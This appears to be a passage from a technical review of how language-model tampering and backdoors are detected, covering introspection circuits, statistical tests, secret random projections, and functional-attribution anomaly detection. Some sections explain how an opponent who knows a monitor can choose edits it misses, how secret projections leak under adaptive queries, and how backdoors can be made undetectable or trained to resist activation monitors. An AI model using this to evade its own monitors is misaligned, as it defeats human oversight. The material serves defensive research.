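Preference training may make a model more reluctant to say "yes", but it must also connect some of the evidence to the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues found some support for the reluctance in their noise study. The base OLMo model could already locate altered sentences better than chance, and preference training later made OLMo answer "No" more often to any question without a clear answer. Reluctance alone can't explain Macar and colleagues' results, because if a model says "yes" equally often with and without an injection, a stricter threshold reduces both rates together.

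Later changes can make the model much more likely to report what it detects. Removing Gemma's refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at an injection strength of 2, but also raised false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Removing a random direction didn't help. The gates remained in place, and the refusal direction is almost unrelated to the direction that separates often-detected concepts from rarely detected ones.

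A lower threshold could explain the whole improvement. Suppose the model's evidence follows a normal distribution and the original false positive rate was really 0.1%, too low to show up reliably. A detection rate of 10.8% then implies that injections shift the evidence by 1.85 standard deviations. The figures after removal imply almost the same shift, 1.81. In any case, few operators would give up a model's refusals to get better reports of tampering.

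Macar and colleagues also trained a bias vector, a fixed vector that they added to the output of one MLP block on every run. They trained it with 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. At layer 29, it raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. The share of trials in which the model detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 points. A lower threshold alone would normally increase false positives, so the bias vector probably also helps the model use the evidence better.

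However, the change also made the model worse at noticing when someone else had written part of its answer, catching 16% of such cases instead of 36%. The model became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers, and its explanations became about half as long. A change that improves reports of one kind of tampering can therefore make reports of another kind worse.

### Attention heads for "whether" and "where"

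*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. The researchers showed three models a list of ten labelled words and added a concept vector at one word or at none. Each model had to answer with that word's label or "none", and only the first token of its answer counted.

The models chose the right word in 44% to 66% of injected trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. They also named a word in 11% to 37% of clean trials, so they were far from reliable detectors. These results are for concepts that had worked best in earlier tests.

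Zou and colleagues found two groups of heads with different roles. About 32 gate heads in the middle layers influence whether the model names a word at all. One or two router heads in a later layer influence which word it names. (Despite the similar name, gate heads are different components from gate features.)

They tested the gate heads as Macar and colleagues tested the gate features, by exchanging their outputs between clean and injected runs:

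| Model | "None" in injected runs | With clean gate heads | Word named in clean runs | With injected gate heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

Another test combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one word with router-head outputs from an injection at a different word. The models named the word matching the router-head outputs in about 38% to 40% of trials, and the word matching the gate-head outputs in 3% to 5%. But when the gate-head outputs came from a run without an injection, router-head outputs from an injected run did not fully restore the reports. A model can therefore have information about where an injection is and still answer "none".

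### Do the two accounts agree?

Both studies found that the decision to report a change is partly separate from information about the change. That information is the concept the vector represents in Macar and colleagues' experiment, and the vector's position in Zou and colleagues' experiment. In both experiments, restoring a small set of components to their clean state suppressed most reports.

The studies disagree about which components matter, but differences between their tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Zou and colleagues altered one word in a list, so attention had to carry the evidence to the token where the answer begins. In Lindsey's procedure, the vector is still present at that token, so MLP blocks can respond to it there. Each study also found the kind of component it searched for most closely, and Zou and colleagues didn't study MLP blocks.

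The gate heads in Gemma-3-12B are between 44% and 58% of the way through the model, whereas Macar and colleagues injected their vector about 60% of the way through Gemma-3-27B. If the larger model has similar heads at a similar depth, they injected the vector after those heads. The two studies may therefore describe different ways of producing a report, and nobody has tested both sets of components on the same task and model.

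Training can create other routes from a model's internal signals to its reports. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report individual internal values, such as the activation of one neuron. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched natural values but often failed to change when the researchers replaced a value, because the models had learned to predict the natural value from other clues. Training on replaced values largely fixed this. The resulting models used partly different sets of attention heads for natural and replaced values, and some of these heads attended to the relevant token only when the researchers had replaced the value there.

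### Why did the models miss random vectors?

When Zou and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random ones of the same length, the models almost never found them, with accuracy of 0.8% for Qwen, 6.7% for Llama and 0% for Gemma. The models named a word no more often than in clean runs. Yet in the noise study, models could easily locate random changes to a sentence.

The size of the vectors isn't the reason. In Llama, each vector was six times as long as the activation it altered. If the 4,096 coordinates were independent with a standard deviation of 1, that would be a change of length 384. An outside monitor that didn't know the direction would need a length of only about 18 to detect the change.

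A model's own layers have more trouble detecting a large random vector because they rescale the residual stream to a standard length before reading it. After rescaling, the vector looks much like an ordinary activation along any particular direction. In the same simplified model, a feature that reads one direction would typically have a value of about 1, as it does on clean text. A concept vector with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to that direction would give a value of about 32. A model that relies on a limited set of learned directions could therefore miss a huge change spread evenly over all of them.

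Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located poorly, and the measurements fit this explanation. In the gate heads, the main change in the information available to attention was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts. But this change lined up better with what the heads respond to, so their response along it was 1.3 to 2.3 times as large.

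The noise study differed in several other ways:

- **Number of changes.** It added new noise at every token of a sentence and in every layer, while Zou and colleagues added one vector at one token in one layer. Sentence length alone doesn't explain the difference, since most models were still about 90% accurate with three-token sentences. Noise in only the first third of the layers also worked slightly better than noise in all of them. Repeated changes at many layers may matter more, because they give later layers many chances to respond and are harder to absorb than one early change.
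- **Possible answers.** The noise study asked which of two sentences had changed. Zou and colleagues also offered "none", so the evidence had to overcome a default answer.
- **Selection.** Zou and colleagues chose the layer, the strength and the concepts that gave the best results for concept vectors. Even among the 3,000 most promising words in the vocabulary, a sample from the bottom tenth gave accuracies of only 2% to 21%.

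Repeating the random-vector test without the "none" option would show how much the default answer matters. If accuracy stayed near chance (10%), the models would probably have no usable information about where the vector was.

### A weighted sum or higher criticism?

The circuit in Gemma resembles a learned weighted sum with a threshold. A simple version is

gate = max(0, b − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − … − wₙcₙ).

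Here b is the gate's activation without an injection, each c is the output of one carrier, and each w is how strongly that carrier suppresses the gate. The model reports an injection when enough gates have low enough activations. This is an interpretation of the experiments, and neither Macar and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues compared their circuits to statistical tests.

Unlike the plain sum described earlier, the formula uses learned weights, and each carrier responds to only one side of a direction. A carrier may also stay at zero until its input passes a threshold, which would reduce the noise from unaffected carriers and help detect sparse signals. Higher criticism also searches for the best cutoff each time, but no part of the circuit is known to do that.

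An experiment with many small simultaneous changes could distinguish the two. Suppose researchers choose 10,000 carriers with equal weights and scale their clean outputs to a standard deviation of 1. They could then raise different numbers of carriers while keeping the total increase at 300:

| Carriers raised | Increase in each | Shift in the sum | Largest excess for higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
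| 10,000 | 0.03 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 1 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | About 24 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations and assume independent, normally distributed outputs. The final column leaves out p-values below 1 in 10,000, as HC+ does. A model that uses a plain weighted sum should detect all three changes equally often, while one that uses something like higher criticism should detect the change to 100 carriers far more often than the other two.

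A sum with a fixed threshold on each carrier would also favour the concentrated change, so a positive result wouldn't prove that the model uses higher criticism. To tell the two methods apart, the researchers would need to vary the number and size of the changes over a wider range, because a fixed threshold should work best for changes of a particular size, while higher criticism should adapt to different sizes.

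The researchers would have to change the carriers' outputs directly, as Macar and colleagues did. Adding vectors to the residual stream wouldn't work as well because Gemma's stream has only 5,376 coordinates, far fewer than the number of carriers, so a vector meant for one carrier would also affect many others. They should also measure the gates, because copying every carrier into a clean run produced a "yes" only about 10% of the time, and much smaller changes might never alter the answer even if the gates respond to them.

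## What if the tamperer knows how the detector works?

The detection rates so far are for edits chosen without regard to the detector. A tamperer who knows which test the monitor runs could choose edits that the test is bad at detecting, so a defender also needs to know the monitor's worst-case power.

### Average and worst-case power

An earlier example compared tests on three kinds of tampering with 10,000 measurements: shifting all of them by 0.03, 100 of them by 2, or ten of them by 4. At a 5% false positive rate, Fisher's method detects these 86%, 94% and 25% of the time. If the three kinds are equally likely, it detects tampering 68% of the time. But an opponent who knows the test can choose the third kind, which it detects only 25% of the time.

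A defender can plan for this by running both Fisher's method and the largest-value test, each at a 2.5% false positive rate. The detection rates are then at least 77%, 89% and 96%, so the worst case is about three times better.

Detection theory often judges a test by its worst case, the signal in some class that gives the highest total of false positives and misses. The minimax risk is the lowest such total that any test can achieve. *On Minimax Exponents of Sparse Testing* (2020) finds limits on this risk by studying signals chosen at random. A test's worst case can't be better than its average, so if the best possible test fails on average against random signals, no test can guarantee success against the hardest one.

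A defender can also choose a test by its worst-case performance. Arias-Castro and colleagues compared two tests for signals that affect very few of p measurements. The chi-square test needs a shift of about p^(1/4) standard deviations, while the largest-value test needs about √(2 log p). With 4,096 measurements, those shifts are 8 and 4.1 standard deviations. Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that, as p grows to infinity, the largest-value test has the highest guaranteed power against such signals.

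### Knowing the monitor's mistakes

Minimax theory usually assumes that the monitor has the right null distribution. A real monitor estimates it from clean examples, and an opponent who obtains the estimate may know where it is wrong.

In the earlier example with 32 layer scores and 200 clean examples, the estimated variance in one direction was 1.96 instead of 1, so the detector would measure a shift of five standard deviations in that direction as only 3.6. A randomly chosen edit is unlikely to point that way, but a tamperer who knows the detector's estimates might find one that does. Publishing a detector's formula, as Min and colleagues did, therefore helps a tamperer less than publishing the means and covariances it learned.

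*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) examines how much it matters whether an opponent sees the data. A test must decide whether the average of many samples has moved, even though an opponent controls a small share of them. One kind of opponent knows the test but must choose the false samples before seeing the real ones, while the other kind sees the real ones first.

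Suppose each sample has 4,096 coordinates, the average moves by 0.2 standard deviations in total, and the opponent controls 5% of the samples. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Canonne and colleagues' formulas require about 2,500 samples if the opponent can't see the data and 6,400 if they can. Hiding the data therefore helps in principle, but the test that needs only 2,500 samples takes an impractical amount of computing. Canonne and colleagues found evidence that any computationally efficient test needs about 6,400 either way.

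### Fixed and secret directions

Suppose a model had only two activations, x and y, which are independent on clean text with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A monitor raises an alarm if x is more than 2.58 from zero, which gives a 1% false positive rate. It catches 92% of edits that add 4 to x. An edit that adds 4 to y is just as large, but it is at right angles to the direction the monitor reads, so it leaves x unchanged. The monitor catches only 1% of these edits, the same as its false positive rate.

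If the monitor instead reads a random direction, chosen anew for each request and kept secret, an opponent can't predict it and so can't keep their edits at right angles to it. Whichever way an edit of length 4 points, the monitor catches it 52% of the time on average. This raises the worst case from 1% to 52% but lowers the best case from 92% to 52%.

A monitor that reads both activations and measures their distance from zero doesn't depend on secrecy, and it catches 87% of these edits in every direction. A secret projection is therefore most useful when reading or storing every activation would take too much compute or memory.

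Like Activation-DiFR's fingerprints, a few random directions capture only a small part of an edit. With 4,096 activations and no clean copy of the model, these are the approximate lengths needed for 90% power at a 1% false positive rate:

| Secret directions read | Length of edit needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 105 |
| 100 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 27 |
| All 4,096 | 18 |

Secret directions work much better when the operator recomputes the request, because 32 numbers are then enough to detect an edit of length 0.7. But in Activation-DiFR the service and the verifier share the random seed, so an intruder who controls the service could also know the directions. The verifier could withhold the seed until the service has committed to its activations, but the service would have to keep the full vectors until then.

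Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR, their token-based check, against an opponent who had adapted to a simpler detector that measures how improbable the output tokens are. The simpler detector fell to near chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

Using a secret subset of the measurements makes a detector harder to fool but less accurate when there is no attack. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) calculates this tradeoff for detectors of edited photographs. It assumes an opponent who can't query the detector but knows everything about it except which features it uses. In an example with 300 independent features, using a secret quarter of them raises the error rate without an attack from 0.003% to 2.3%. An alteration that nearly always fools the full detector fools the reduced one about 68% of the time.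 The protection was stronger when the features were correlated.

### How long does a secret last?

A random projection is reliable only if its inputs don't depend on the secret. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, illustrate this with a simple method for estimating a vector's squared length. The method multiplies each coordinate by a secret random sign, adds the results and squares the total. The estimate is correct on average, but if a vector of 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1, matches the signs exactly, it is 4,096 times too large.

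If people see the results and respond to them, their inputs can start to depend on the secret, even if they mean no harm. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that no fixed projection can keep estimating lengths reliably if an opponent can choose each input after seeing earlier results. The number of inputs the opponent needs to make the estimates fail grows only polynomially with the size of the projection.

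A well-chosen secret projection to k numbers can handle exponentially many inputs if they are all fixed in advance, but *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) shows that it can handle only about k² if each input can depend on earlier answers. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 1,000 inputs for k = 32 and 10,000 for k = 100. Changing the rule that turns the k numbers into an answer doesn't help much if the projection stays the same.

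A monitor reveals information whenever a user can tell that it raised an alarm, for example because a fallback message replaced the answer. An operator can limit this by sending alarms only to staff and by changing the projection often. Changing the projection takes little compute if the operator has stored the clean activations, since the monitor can project them again to get the new null distribution.

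*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) shows how much renewing secrets can help in a related problem, where an opponent tries to remove a watermark from a generated image with a small change. A long-lived secret was unsafe once the opponent could send the detector a batch of queries. When each image also had its own one-time secret, no efficient opponent could do noticeably better than someone adding random noise √2 times as large as the opponent's change. Nobody seems to have proved a similar result for activation monitors.

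### A game between attacker and defender

Secret directions don't solve the problem of backdoors, which someone plants before the defender receives the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this case as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from an agreed class.
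2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

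This is detection at run time, because the defender judges one input as it arrives. The defender has the function's full description and can run it on other inputs, but doesn't have the original for comparison.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, or see it before choosing the original function, the two functions could swap roles and there would be no basis for calling either one normal.

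With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which every possible combination of outputs is given by some function in the class. The defender can win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but otherwise can't be sure of doing so.

The proof uses a defence that combines many imperfect predictions. The defender takes a random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and learns from them to predict the function's answer on the input being checked. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changed the answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the function's answer.

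For example, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs and, with enough repetitions, bounds the error rate at about 1.5%. If the VC dimension were 8 billion, about one for each weight in Llama-3-8B, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion.

This defence can take exponential time. With realistic computing, Christiano and colleagues proved that:

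- If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defence exists.
- An efficient defence can exist even when efficient learning is impossible, at least when programs can consult a shared random function.
- No efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, under two cryptographic assumptions. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell it from a scrambled version of any equivalent program of the same size.

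Some defences examine how the function reached its answer, as activation monitors do. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count the tests. If a tree has 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs reach a leaf 20 or more tests deep. But if two trees differ on the trigger and on at most one input in a trillion overall, at least one of them must apply about 20 tests to the trigger. An unusually deep leaf is therefore a good sign of a backdoor.

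The same idea can fail if the defender looks at each part of the computation separately. Christiano and colleagues give a backdoored logical formula in which every component receives a fairly common pattern of inputs, even when the input contains the trigger. They suggest that a defender might need to rewrite such a formula before examining it.

Real attackers can choose their triggers, which makes defence harder than in the game. But defence may also be easier in practice, because attackers may not be able to scramble a language model as the proof requires, and defenders may have records of how the model was trained.

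### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Christiano and colleagues focused on run-time detection because inspecting a model without its trigger can be hopeless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two kinds of inspector in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

If secure digital signatures exist, a tamperer can backdoor any classifier so that an inspector who can only send inputs and read the answers can't efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Even an inspector with the weights and training data can't efficiently distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, but this has been proved only for certain simple networks with random features and at most one hidden layer. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve some well-studied problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice. *Statistically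 Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to a restricted class of deep networks, for which even unlimited computing power barely helps the inspector.

These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't show that ordinary backdoors are hard to detect. Most backdoors in the monitoring experiments came from training on examples that contained a trigger, and Min and colleagues' monitor caught the great majority of triggered prompts. The results for inspectors with full access don't cover ordinary language models. None of the theorems covers edits made by serving software, which recomputing the request can still expose.

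An operator might also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds random noise to each input. This defence works only if the operator knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input, and if disabling the backdoor takes a lot of noise, that noise could make the model useless on clean inputs.

### Asking whether trusted examples explain an answer

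Training a model against activation monitors can sharply reduce their power. In April 2026, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, responded with a method that doesn't examine activations at all. It tests whether the model handles a new input in the same way as a small set of trusted examples:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by randomly nudging its weights, while keeping them close to the trained values.
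2. For each copy, measure the loss on every trusted example. The loss is low when the model gives the expected answer a high probability.
3. Measure the loss on the new input too, treating the original model's own answer as the expected one.
4. Calculate how closely the new input's losses correlate with those of each trusted example across the copies. Raise an alarm if the average correlation is too low.

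If two inputs rely on the same weights, a small change to those weights that raises the loss on one should also affect the loss on the other. Suppose the loss on a trusted example depends only on weight A. If the loss on a new input also depends only on A, the two losses have a correlation of 1. If it depends only on weight B, the correlation is 0, and if it depends on both, but twice as strongly on B, the correlation is 0.45.

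A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, so it tends to rely on weight changes that barely affect ordinary inputs. This hides the backdoor from normal testing but also lowers its correlation with the trusted examples.

Keenan and colleagues compared the method with four detectors that read activations. The table shows AUROCs for fully trained backdoors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B:

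| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Trigger inferred from context, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to resist activation monitors, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The activation detectors did well on simple triggers but much worse when the model had to infer the trigger from context. They also did worse against the backdoor trained to resist them, though one detector still reached 0.910.

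A detector with an AUROC of 0.982 can still miss many triggered inputs at a strict threshold. If the scores for clean and triggered inputs are normally distributed with equal spread, the detector would catch about 74% of triggered inputs at a 1% false positive rate. On image models, the method also did worse when the attacker had altered very few training examples. On a scale where 0.5 means no improvement and 1 is perfect, its average score fell from 0.93 when 5% of the training examples were altered to 0.63 when 0.1% were. The best rival scored 0.59 at the lower rate.

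The resistant model was trained to evade activation monitors, not functional attribution, so the perfect detection score on that model doesn't show what would happen if the attacker knew about functional attribution. The defender also needs trusted examples on which both the model's answers and its internal workings are normal. Detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

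Functional attribution needs many runs of the model and calculations of how its loss depends on the weights, whereas most activation monitors need only one run. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it only on requests that an activation monitor has flagged. This second check would miss any tampering that gets past the monitor, so an operator who expects an informed opponent could also use functional attribution on a random sample of the unflagged requests.
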